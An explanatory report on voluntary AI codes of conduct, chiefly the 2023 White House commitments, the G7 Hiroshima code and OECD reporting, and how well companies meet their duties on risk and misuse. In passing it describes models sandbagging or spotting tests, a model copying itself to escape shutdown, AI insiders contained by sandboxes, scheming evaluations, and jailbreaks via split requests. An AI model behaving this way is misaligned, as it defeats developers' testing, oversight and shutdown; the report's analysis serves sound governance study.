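# What voluntary AI codes of conduct require of companies building advanced systems: duties on risk and misuse

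## What a voluntary code is and which duties it contains

A voluntary code of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of duties that no law requires a company to accept. A company that has publicly accepted a code is a signatory. The main codes for advanced AI are meant for developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. They can perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing, programming and answering questions. The first of these codes came in July 2023, when seven American companies accepted a list of commitments that the White House had brokered. Later codes came from the G7 group of large democracies, a summit in Seoul, the European Union, Canada, China and Britain. The latest is the White House Accord of 2026.

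### Codes, laws, standards and company frameworks

A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, whereas a law binds every company within its reach, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that is specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet that obligation. Developers that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance by other means. Even for signatories, adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" under the code's own terms.

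Technical standards are narrower than codes. A standards body publishes a specification for one job, detailed enough that different engineers will do it the same way. For example, the EU code's list of security measures includes 802.1X, which specifies how to check a device before it joins a network. Codes refer to existing standards and call for new ones where needed. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* encourages companies to help standards bodies write specifications for testing, cybersecurity and public reporting.

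A company safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The company can rewrite it. Codes and frameworks are often used together. In 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework each when they accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced in the policy archive AGORA). The code listed topics for the frameworks to cover but left most of the content to each company. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review on which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised.

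### Why governments and companies have used codes

Legislation is slow, and several codes are explicitly stopgaps. According to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the companies that made these commitments in 2023 intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The G7 code is likewise meant for companies to follow while governments develop more lasting rules.

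Governments also lacked evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to those risks. A code is easier to revise than a statute if it turns out to be wrong.

Voluntary codes appeal to companies partly because they allow some freedom. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. In the EU, companies also have a more practical reason to sign. The law firm AKD, in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, expects signatories to have less administrative work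 and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance some other way.

Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Codes may also delay the laws they are supposed to precede. When the White House commitments appeared, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was an open question whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

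### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to write a program that locks a hospital's records until the hospital pays. An accident is harm that nobody intends. A model might write faulty code for the hospital's booking system, which an engineer installs without checking it properly, and a week of appointments is lost. Loss of control, as the European Commission's code defines it, covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For example, a model might copy itself to a rented server and keep running after its developer has switched off the original.

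Bengio and colleagues group accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from malicious use. Keeping all three separate helps when reading codes, because the remedies differ. A developer can make misuse harder by checking who its customers are and refusing some of their requests. Those checks do nothing about a model that acts on its own inside the developer's network, where no customer is involved. Better containment of the model will not catch an ordinary bug in a hospital's booking system.

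### Six kinds of duty, followed through one model

Most of what the codes require on these dangers falls into six categories: assessing risk, deciding whether to proceed, securing the model, monitoring use and reporting incidents, disclosing information, and assigning responsibility inside the company. Some codes add other duties, such as labelling AI-made images or working on climate and health. A hypothetical example shows where each of the six applies.

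Suppose a developer trains a model, Sieve, to read computer code, and it turns out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. Security teams could use Sieve to find flaws and repair them, but criminals could use it to find flaws first and break in. The G7 code lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to test for, but adds that they "could also have useful defensive applications". So nobody can deal with the risk simply by forbidding the capability, because that would also take it away from security teams.

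**Assess risk.** This duty begins during training. The developer works out how Sieve could do harm and then runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One evaluation might give Sieve 200 programs with known flaws and count how many flaws it finds and how many of those it writes a working attack for. In red-teaming, which is less structured, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. A red-teamer might pose as a security researcher or split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues report that splitting requests this way still sometimes gets harmful answers out of models.

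The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Say Sieve finds 30 of the 200 flaws when testers ask once and give it no tools, but 120 when they let it run the programs, take notes and try again. A determined attacker would get closer to 120. Drawing out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation. The EU code requires testers to at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model, and to reduce the risk that the model holds back during the test. That risk has some basis, because Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability pass unnoticed.

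**Decide whether to proceed.** A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For Sieve, the threshold might be the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major operating system without expert help. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because of the money involved. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that has just spent that much will be tempted to set the threshold slightly above its model's score.

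If Sieve crosses the threshold, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower risk. It might train Sieve to refuse requests for working attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit access to the strongest version to security firms it has vetted. Then it assesses the remaining risk. Signatories of the Seoul commitments agree to continue only if that risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

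A code can require companies to test a model without requiring them to act on the results. Ee and O'Brien noticed this gap in the 2023 White House commitments, which called for red-teaming but did not explicitly connect its results to the decision to release a model.

**Securing the model** involves protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a thief with Sieve's weights could use it to find software flaws without the filters or the vetting. Protection therefore has to start well before release, as soon as the weights are worth stealing. The G7 code includes limits on access to the weights and a programme to detect insider threats. In the EU code, the possible insiders include AI models as well as employees, and the measures against them include sandboxes, closed computing environments meant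 to keep a model from reaching anything outside. Sandboxing is an obvious precaution for Sieve, which is good at finding ways into software. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download gives up this protection permanently, because it cannot recall them.

**Monitor use and report incidents.** Developers cannot anticipate every customer when they test a model before release. Some months after Sieve goes on sale, one account begins to submit the control software of water-treatment plants, piece by piece, and asks each time for a way past the login. Monitoring lets the developer see the pattern, close the account and look for others like it. If an attack has already shut down a plant, that is a serious incident, meaning an event in which a model led to grave harm, such as a death, a major security breach or a failure of critical infrastructure. Reporting it to an authority or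 to other developers lets people outside the company protect themselves. The EU code also treats near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, as grounds for reviewing the risk assessment.

Companies usually fulfil the duty to **disclose** through a model report, a document on one model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. They often call the public version a system card. In Sieve's case, outside researchers need enough detail to judge whether the tests were any good, but a full account of how red-teamers got past the filters would also serve as instructions for doing so. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets, to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Signatories should still share the more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their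 home governments. How much a company publishes depends a good deal on who judges what is disproportionate, and the company itself makes that judgment first.

**Assign responsibility.** Someone at the developer must be responsible for the decision on Sieve, have the staff and computing power to examine it properly, and be able to delay a launch. This duty applies from the first day of training. The other five depend on it, because an alarming test result is of little use if it reaches only a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. The European Commission's code gives large companies an example in which the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development.

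The developer has to repeat these duties as the system changes. If it later gives Sieve the ability to browse the internet, the old test results no longer describe the product, and the developer has to start the assessment again.

### Three questions to ask of any duty

The codes word their duties with different strength, as their provisions on incidents show. Signatories of the EU code "will investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents". The G7 code is weaker. Under it, organisations "should collaborate with other organizations" to share and report relevant information and, weaker still, "are further encouraged to maintain appropriate documentation of reported incidents". "Will" states a commitment, "should" states an expectation, and a company can ignore an encouragement without breaking a commitment. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible" can leave little obligation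 even where the verb is strong. For example, signatories of the EU code "will publish" summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Voluntary codes often leave open who checks compliance. It may be the company itself, an authority, the public, or an independent external evaluator, meaning a tester with no financial or managerial dependence on the developer. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, a 2023 Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that some of the new commitments called for outside oversight without detailing who would do the auditing. Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on those commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the average was 53%. That average is hard to interpret because only one of the eight commitments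 obliged companies to publish anything, so a company with a low score may have kept its commitments in ways outsiders can't see.

Most codes set no formal consequences for a breach. Wang and colleagues list the absence of penalties among the main weaknesses of voluntary measures, since a company that breaks a commitment risks only embarrassment, and only if someone notices. The EU code's safety chapter contains no fines either, but the code is backed by the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall. A signatory that ignores the EU code therefore breaks a promise and weakens its evidence that it obeys the law.

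## The 2023 White House commitments

Companies accepted the White House commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The administration consulted 20 other governments while drafting the commitments, and the G7 code later built on them.

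The first seven companies accepted the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The September group accepted a revised version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, with the same eight commitments but a different scope and some new caveats.

### What the companies promised

The first commitment is to red-team models, using both employees and outsiders. Companies promise to give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a model can do when it uses tools or controls physical systems; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. They also promise to draw on independent experts for every major public release of a model within scope. The commitment sets no minimum amount of testing, so it doesn't rule out rushed tests. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises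 to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. The duty also depends on public release, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments don't connect red-teaming to the release decision. They also warned that outside experts might test an early version of a model, which the company then changes before launch. Companies did not promise to have outsiders test the final version, or to brief senior managers on the results before they decide whether to release the model.

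The second commitment, on information sharing, is weaker than its title suggests. Companies agree to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly promise only to establish or join a forum that develops shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about risks, but a company could join one and never report a dangerous finding. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded such a body, the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might calm fears that antitrust law would stop competitors from cooperating on safety.

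The third commitment covers the security of unreleased model weights. Companies promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The insider programme has to be consistent with how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards its secrets badly could guard its weights badly too and still comply. The commitment does not apply to deliberate publication. Meta was already letting anyone download some of its most advanced models in 2023, and Ee and O'Brien found no guidance on how a company should decide whether to do that.

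Under the fourth commitment, companies agree to give outsiders an incentive to report flaws. They can set up bounties, contests or prizes, or extend an existing bug bounty, which pays people for finding security holes, to cover AI systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked companies' safety work, told Transformer that the wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards and are a main route to misuse.

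In the sixth commitment, companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new models within scope. These reports "should include" safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may leave out dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The commitment sets no deadline, so a report published two months after a model goes on sale would still meet it.

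The remaining three commitments have less to do with misuse, though the fifth could make some fraud harder. In it, companies promise watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made audio and images. It does not cover text, and Ee and O'Brien noted that this leaves out written disinformation. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to research on societal risks, privacy and the protection of children. In the eighth, they agree to develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about the technology.

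Of the six kinds of duty in the previous section, the commitments cover assessment, security and disclosure. They set no risk threshold and do not require companies to monitor how customers use a model or to report serious incidents. The closest they come to assigning responsibility is a general promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products.

### Which models are within scope

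The July commitments apply to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. In September the threshold became "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

The difference matters most for companies with weaker models. Suppose a company's best model is much weaker than GPT-4, and it builds a better one that still doesn't match GPT-4. The July wording requires no red-teaming or report for the new model, while the September wording requires both because the model is better than the company's previous best. This made the commitments meaningful for companies such as Salesforce and Adobe, which could otherwise have signed them and never released a model they covered.

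Neither version covers a model weaker than the company's own flagship, even if it is cheaper and reaches far more people. The word "overall" creates another gap. Sieve, the hypothetical model from the previous section, is unusually good at finding software flaws. If it were mediocre at everything else, it might not be more powerful overall than its developer's general-purpose model, in which case the developer could release it without any of these duties. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to 2023 or to the day of each release. For the July group, the first reading would by now cover almost any new flagship, while the second covers only models more powerful overall than any already released.

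The scope clause applies only "where commitments mention particular models". The commitments to join a forum and to research societal risks don't mention any, so they apply whatever a company releases.

The September version also contains caveats that the July version lacks. Companies need to give attention to each risk area only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for an image generator, which doesn't need to be tested for nuclear risks, but the company decides what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. Including contracts is odd because companies write many of their own, and a confidentiality clause could give a company a reason not to tell other developers about a flaw.

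### How long the commitments last

The commitments remain in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues. This clause sets no end date and does not depend on who is president. It also doesn't specify which country's regulation counts or who decides when the condition is met. A company might argue that the EU's AI Act already meets the condition, at least for models sold in Europe. The White House Accord of 2026 does not meet it because the accord is voluntary.

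In 2025, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The commitments were separate from that order, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them. On the plain reading of the clause, they still apply.

A signatory can leave doubt about whether it still follows the commitments, as Anthropic did in 2025. In November 2024, the company had a page on its website explaining how it was meeting them. Around the start of March 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that several of the Biden-era promises had disappeared from the site. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the removal was unintentional and wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments" (quoted in People of Color in Tech,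 2025).

By August 2025 Anthropic was again maintaining a page on how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which it last updated on July 23, 2026. This supports Clark's account that the company had not withdrawn. However, the page is Anthropic's own description of its conduct, and it does not show what the other 15 signatories have done since 2025. Companies have no obligation to announce that they have stopped following the commitments.

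### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The most detailed check on the commitments is a study by Wang and colleagues, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a phrase in the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a 1 if they found enough public evidence from the company itself and a 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count.

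The 53% average given in the previous section comes from the published paper's results, although its abstract gives 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
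| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% (22.9% in the paper's results) |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

One indicator on weight security, for example, comes from the promise of "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights specifically, and restrictions on data or code did not count. The authors chose each company's flagship model, collected its policies and technical reports, and used an AI search engine to look for anything they had missed. Two of them scored the company independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the study's 480 scores (75.6%), and all four authors discussed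 the rest.

A longer version of the paper gives the reasons for each score. OpenAI received the point because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Inflection did not, because the restrictions it described covered data and code. Anthropic did not either, because its safety framework discussed tools for managing access but, as Wang and colleagues read it, did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. Microsoft got the point for access controls on its "AI technology" and for logging access requests, though in Wang and colleagues' summary its statement is hardly more specific about weights than Anthropic's. The commitment has only three indicators, so missing this point lowered Anthropic's score from 100% to 67%.

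The average score for weight security has a similar problem. In the published paper, 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. But the tables in the longer version give Palantir full marks by default, on the grounds that it was not a developer of frontier models. That leaves ten zeros and raises the average to 23%, the second figure in the table above.

Default points also account for much of the 92% score for marking AI-made content. Eight of the 16 companies did not make audio or image models, so they received all four points by default. These 32 points are about an eighth of all the points in the study. Without those points, the companies earned 50% of the points available to them.

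In other places the scoring is harsher than the commitments. Companies could either set up a new bounty or extend an old one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Google, Amazon and Meta therefore scored 50% for doing one of them, which is all the commitments require. If either option earned full marks, eight of the 16 companies would pass and the average would be 50% instead of 34%.

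The results for other commitments are easier to accept. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives, but only five published safety evaluations covering severe risks. The firm part of the information-sharing commitment required only that companies join a forum, and all 16 had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Nine also earned the point for sharing non-public information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared such information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

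### What a zero on security means

A score of zero on weight security does not show whether a company protects its model weights badly or protects them well without publishing that information. The security commitment did not require companies to publish it.

How much we can infer from a zero depends on how often companies with strong security stay silent. Suppose 60% of companies with strong security and 90% of companies with weak security publish nothing about it. If half of all companies have weak security, a zero raises the probability that a company is one of them only from 50% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that many careful companies stay silent, because a detailed account of their defences would help attackers. Silence about a capability would be much stronger evidence that a company lacks it, since companies like to advertise their capabilities.

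Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this, including that companies may meet commitments without publishing evidence and that full transparency about security could undermine it. They respond that the commitments were public and prominent, that companies say they support transparency, and that scoring only companies' own publications gives each company control over its score. They also note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, and argue that others could therefore disclose more without becoming less secure.

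That is a good reason to criticise companies for saying nothing. It doesn't show that their security is weak, so the abstract's phrase "systemically poor performance" on weight security overstates the evidence. The argument about safe disclosure is also poorly supported in places. Apart from Palantir's default mark, only Anthropic earned the point for an insider-threat programme, and one company's choice doesn't show that the same disclosure would be safe for everyone.

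A high score can also mislead. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with extending its bug bounty to problems with its models, citing a page from 2023. In 2024, Transformer reported that the bounty excluded such problems. The two may have been describing different schemes or rules, but a company's announcement cannot settle whether the bounty covered these problems. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit helpful steps without deducting points for contrary ones.

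The study cannot show whether signing changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and includes no companies that refused to sign. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, which the study suggests may be because the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because membership was itself the evidence for two of the 30 points, but those two points are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes.

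In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on information sharing, outside reporting and public reporting. Her findings broadly agree with the study's, which is some reassurance that the study's pattern is not just a product of its scoring rules. But she also relied heavily on the companies' own accounts.

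Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommend fitting duties to a company's role, since rules on securing model weights make little sense for a business that mostly uses other companies' models. Finally, they recommend that companies publish regular reports, perhaps starting six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

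If companies promised to report regularly on weight security, outsiders could learn more from an omission, because it would break that promise. But the reports would not show that a company's account was true. An independent external evaluator could inspect the defences in private and publish only whether the company had met its security commitment. The companies promised no such inspection in 2023, so outsiders still cannot tell which of the zeros reflect poor protection.

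## The G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a joint effort to address the risks of generative AI, at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October that year, their leaders agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The G7 code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models (large models that developers can adapt for many products). The code gives no test for "most advanced", such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing power. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may all endorse it. Its duties cover design, development, deployment and use, so they can apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff. By contrast, the red-teaming duty in the 2023 White House commitments,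 a forerunner of the code, applied only to public releases.

The code calls on organisations to take eleven actions:

1. Test for risks and reduce them, both during development and after release.
2. Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release.
3. Publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do.
4. Share information about risks and incidents.
5. Adopt and publish risk management policies.
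6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Mark AI-made content where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce risks.
9. Prioritise AI for problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

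The first six contain nearly everything on risk and misuse.

### Testing for seven risks

Under action 1, developers should test their systems in secure environments at several checkpoints, particularly before deployment. They should use both internal and independent external testers.

Repeated testing matters because a model can become dangerous long before its launch. Halfway through training, engineers might already be running Sieve, the hypothetical flaw-finding model from the first section, on the company's own network. A single test of the finished product would come too late to protect that network. Developers should also seek to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, which could help a tester find where a dangerous ability came from.

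The provision on external testers doesn't specify how many of the checkpoints they should cover, what access they need or whether they may publish their findings. A developer could hire a consultancy for two days before launch, do the rest of the testing itself and still claim to have followed action 1.

When they design these tests, organisations commit to "devote attention" to seven risks, where these are relevant:

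- nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, including help for people who could not otherwise develop or obtain one;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- risks to health and safety, for example when a system controls machinery or interferes with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- risks to society and individuals, such as harmful bias and violations of privacy law;
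- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that starts a chain reaction and harms up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

The first five are close to the White House list. The chain reaction is unusual because it describes how harm spreads, whatever caused it. Suppose a criminal uses Sieve to disable a company that processes card payments, and thousands of shops can't sell food for three days. Testing Sieve alone wouldn't reveal that danger, because the damage depends on how many shops rely on the same company. The developer would also have to study the systems around the model.

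"Devote attention" is a weak requirement, because a developer could consider one of these risks, decide that it doesn't apply and run no test. The next commitment is more demanding because it connects testing to mitigation. Organisations commit to work with others to "assess and adopt mitigation measures" for these risks, though the code sets no standard for how much risk may remain.

The code comes closest to a rule on release in its introduction, which states that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". That could rule out a launch or even further training. But the code doesn't define "substantial", so Sieve's developer could decide for itself that its filters had reduced the risk enough.

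### Misuse monitoring, disclosure and security

Under Action 2 of the G7 code, organisations should monitor for misuse, incidents and emerging risks after deployment and "take appropriate action to address these". The White House commitments did not require companies to monitor how customers use a model. In the water-treatment example, Sieve's developer should therefore be looking for accounts like the one that keeps asking for ways past a login. The company decides whether to then close the account, warn the plants or call the police. The code has no separate provision for developers that publish their models' weights, who can do very little of this monitoring because customers run the model on their own computers.

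Action 3 calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases". These should cover the developer's safety evaluations, the model's capabilities and limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. The code describes this red-teaming as a check on "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", which ties it to the release decision more closely than the White House text did. However, the code sets no pass mark, so a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. It could also leave the result out, because the code lists the reports' contents only as examples.

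Under action 4, organisations "work towards" reporting incidents and sharing information with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information covers evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Reports of such attempts could be particularly useful to other companies, since someone who finds a jailbreak that works on one company's model will probably try it on others. The Hiroshima code doesn't define an incident and, unlike the EU code, sets no deadline for reporting one. The Hiroshima code also requires that reporting protect intellectual property, which gives a company a reason to withhold technical details.

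Action 5 covers the policies behind these decisions. Organisations should establish ways to identify and reduce risks, make clear who is accountable, train their staff and update the policies regularly. They "are expected to" disclose the policies. A company could meet these expectations with a policy that never commits it to delaying a release.

Some of the security measures in action 6, including the standard for insider-threat programmes, repeat the White House commitments. The G7 added physical security, an assessment of cybersecurity risks, a process for managing vulnerabilities and regular reviews. The reviews matter because model weights become more valuable as models improve, so defences that were adequate for an older model may not prevent the theft of a newer one.

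### What organisations commit to and what the code leaves out

The strength of the wording changes from one duty to the next, sometimes within a single action:

| Wording | Examples |
|---|---|
| "commit" or "commitment" | Devote attention to the seven risks; work with others on mitigations; invest in safety research; review security regularly |
| "should" | Monitor for misuse; publish transparency reports; store weights securely; share information with authorities as appropriate |
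| "are encouraged to" | Consider bounties for finding flaws; keep records of reported incidents; tell users when they are dealing with AI |

The strength of the code's wording does not match the seriousness of the risk. Organisations "commit" to invest in research but only "should" monitor for misuse, even though monitoring might stop an attack in progress. The G7 governments also wrote "organizations commit" in a document that no organisation had to sign, so a company makes these commitments only if it chooses to endorse the code.

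The code sets no risk thresholds, although it uses words such as "unreasonable" and "substantial" that seem to need them. It also sets no deadlines for transparency or incident reports. It names nobody to check compliance, but in it the G7 governments promised to develop monitoring tools with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body.

### The OECD reporting framework

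In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

The original version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, each matched to some of the eleven actions. Companies had to explain how they identify misuse, how they test whether a model is ready to leave development, and how the results affect what they do next. Other questions covered incident records, programmes for detecting insider threats, and limits on access to model weights. Only one question asked for a yes or no, and companies could answer the rest at any length.

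The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least once every 12 months, answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but not that its answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its page of participants for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but a journalist, an employee or a rival would usually have to notice the problem first.

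By late November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, many of which reported in both years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all reported in 2025, but Meta and xAI did not. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged by May 2026 to report under a new version of the framework. Meta and xAI were not among them. The French developer Mistral AI made the pledge but had no report on the list six months later. Amazon and the Japanese company SoftBank also made it, but by then their latest reports were more than a year old.

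The total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers follow the code. The 2026 reports include one from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and one from a preparatory school in Korea. With version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, the OECD set out to attract small companies and organisations that only use AI systems.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also has more precise questions for developers. One is how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", a word the G7 left undefined. Another is who has the authority to deploy a model, what evidence they need and who must approve the decision. Developers also tick boxes to show whether they use independent red-teamers and whether they restrict a system's internet access during tests. These questions cover two of the code's weakest points, thresholds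 and release decisions, but organisations have no duty to set a threshold and can describe their other decision criteria instead.

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covers 20 organisations and was published before the five other 2025 reports arrived. According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations reported red-teaming and using AI tools to help with testing. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, which the code does not require. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced evaluations and to focus on systemic risks.

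The findings on misuse are less detailed. Organisations reported that they moderate outputs, release systems in stages and have plans for responding to incidents, but the summary has no figures on how much misuse they caught or how quickly. It does show a problem with action 3, because companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders can't read.

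When it announced the results, the OECD (2025) stated that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence shows only that these developers say they are taking such steps. The sample also leaves out every company that chose not to report.

### Two answers to one question

The answers vary widely. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed this partly to the questionnaire's lack of structure. One example is the question on how organisations test whether a model is ready to leave development.

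OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how outsiders tested its models. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also lists outside organisations that tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes. Two independent labs, METR and Apollo, tested the o1 model. METR examined how well it could work autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, which broadly means deceiving people in pursuit of a hidden goal.

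Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence referring readers to a section of the company's website. Thirty-three of its 39 answers consist almost entirely of such references.

This doesn't mean that Anthropic tested its models less. Its website may well contain more detail than OpenAI's answer, and referring to it avoids repetition. On misuse, for example, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* explains that the company updates its detection methods based on how people use its models. But Anthropic can change that page at any time, and did so as recently as July 2026, so someone who follows a reference from the 2025 report may find a different answer from the one Anthropic originally gave. It is easier to hold OpenAI to its answer because the text stays the same.

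OpenAI's answer is fuller, but its example of good practice is GPT-4o, the same model whose internal tests the company had rushed through in a week, according to the Washington Post report mentioned in the previous section. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's answer concerns external red-teamers and the Post's report concerns the company's own tests. Still, someone who read only the OECD report would get a flattering picture of OpenAI's testing.

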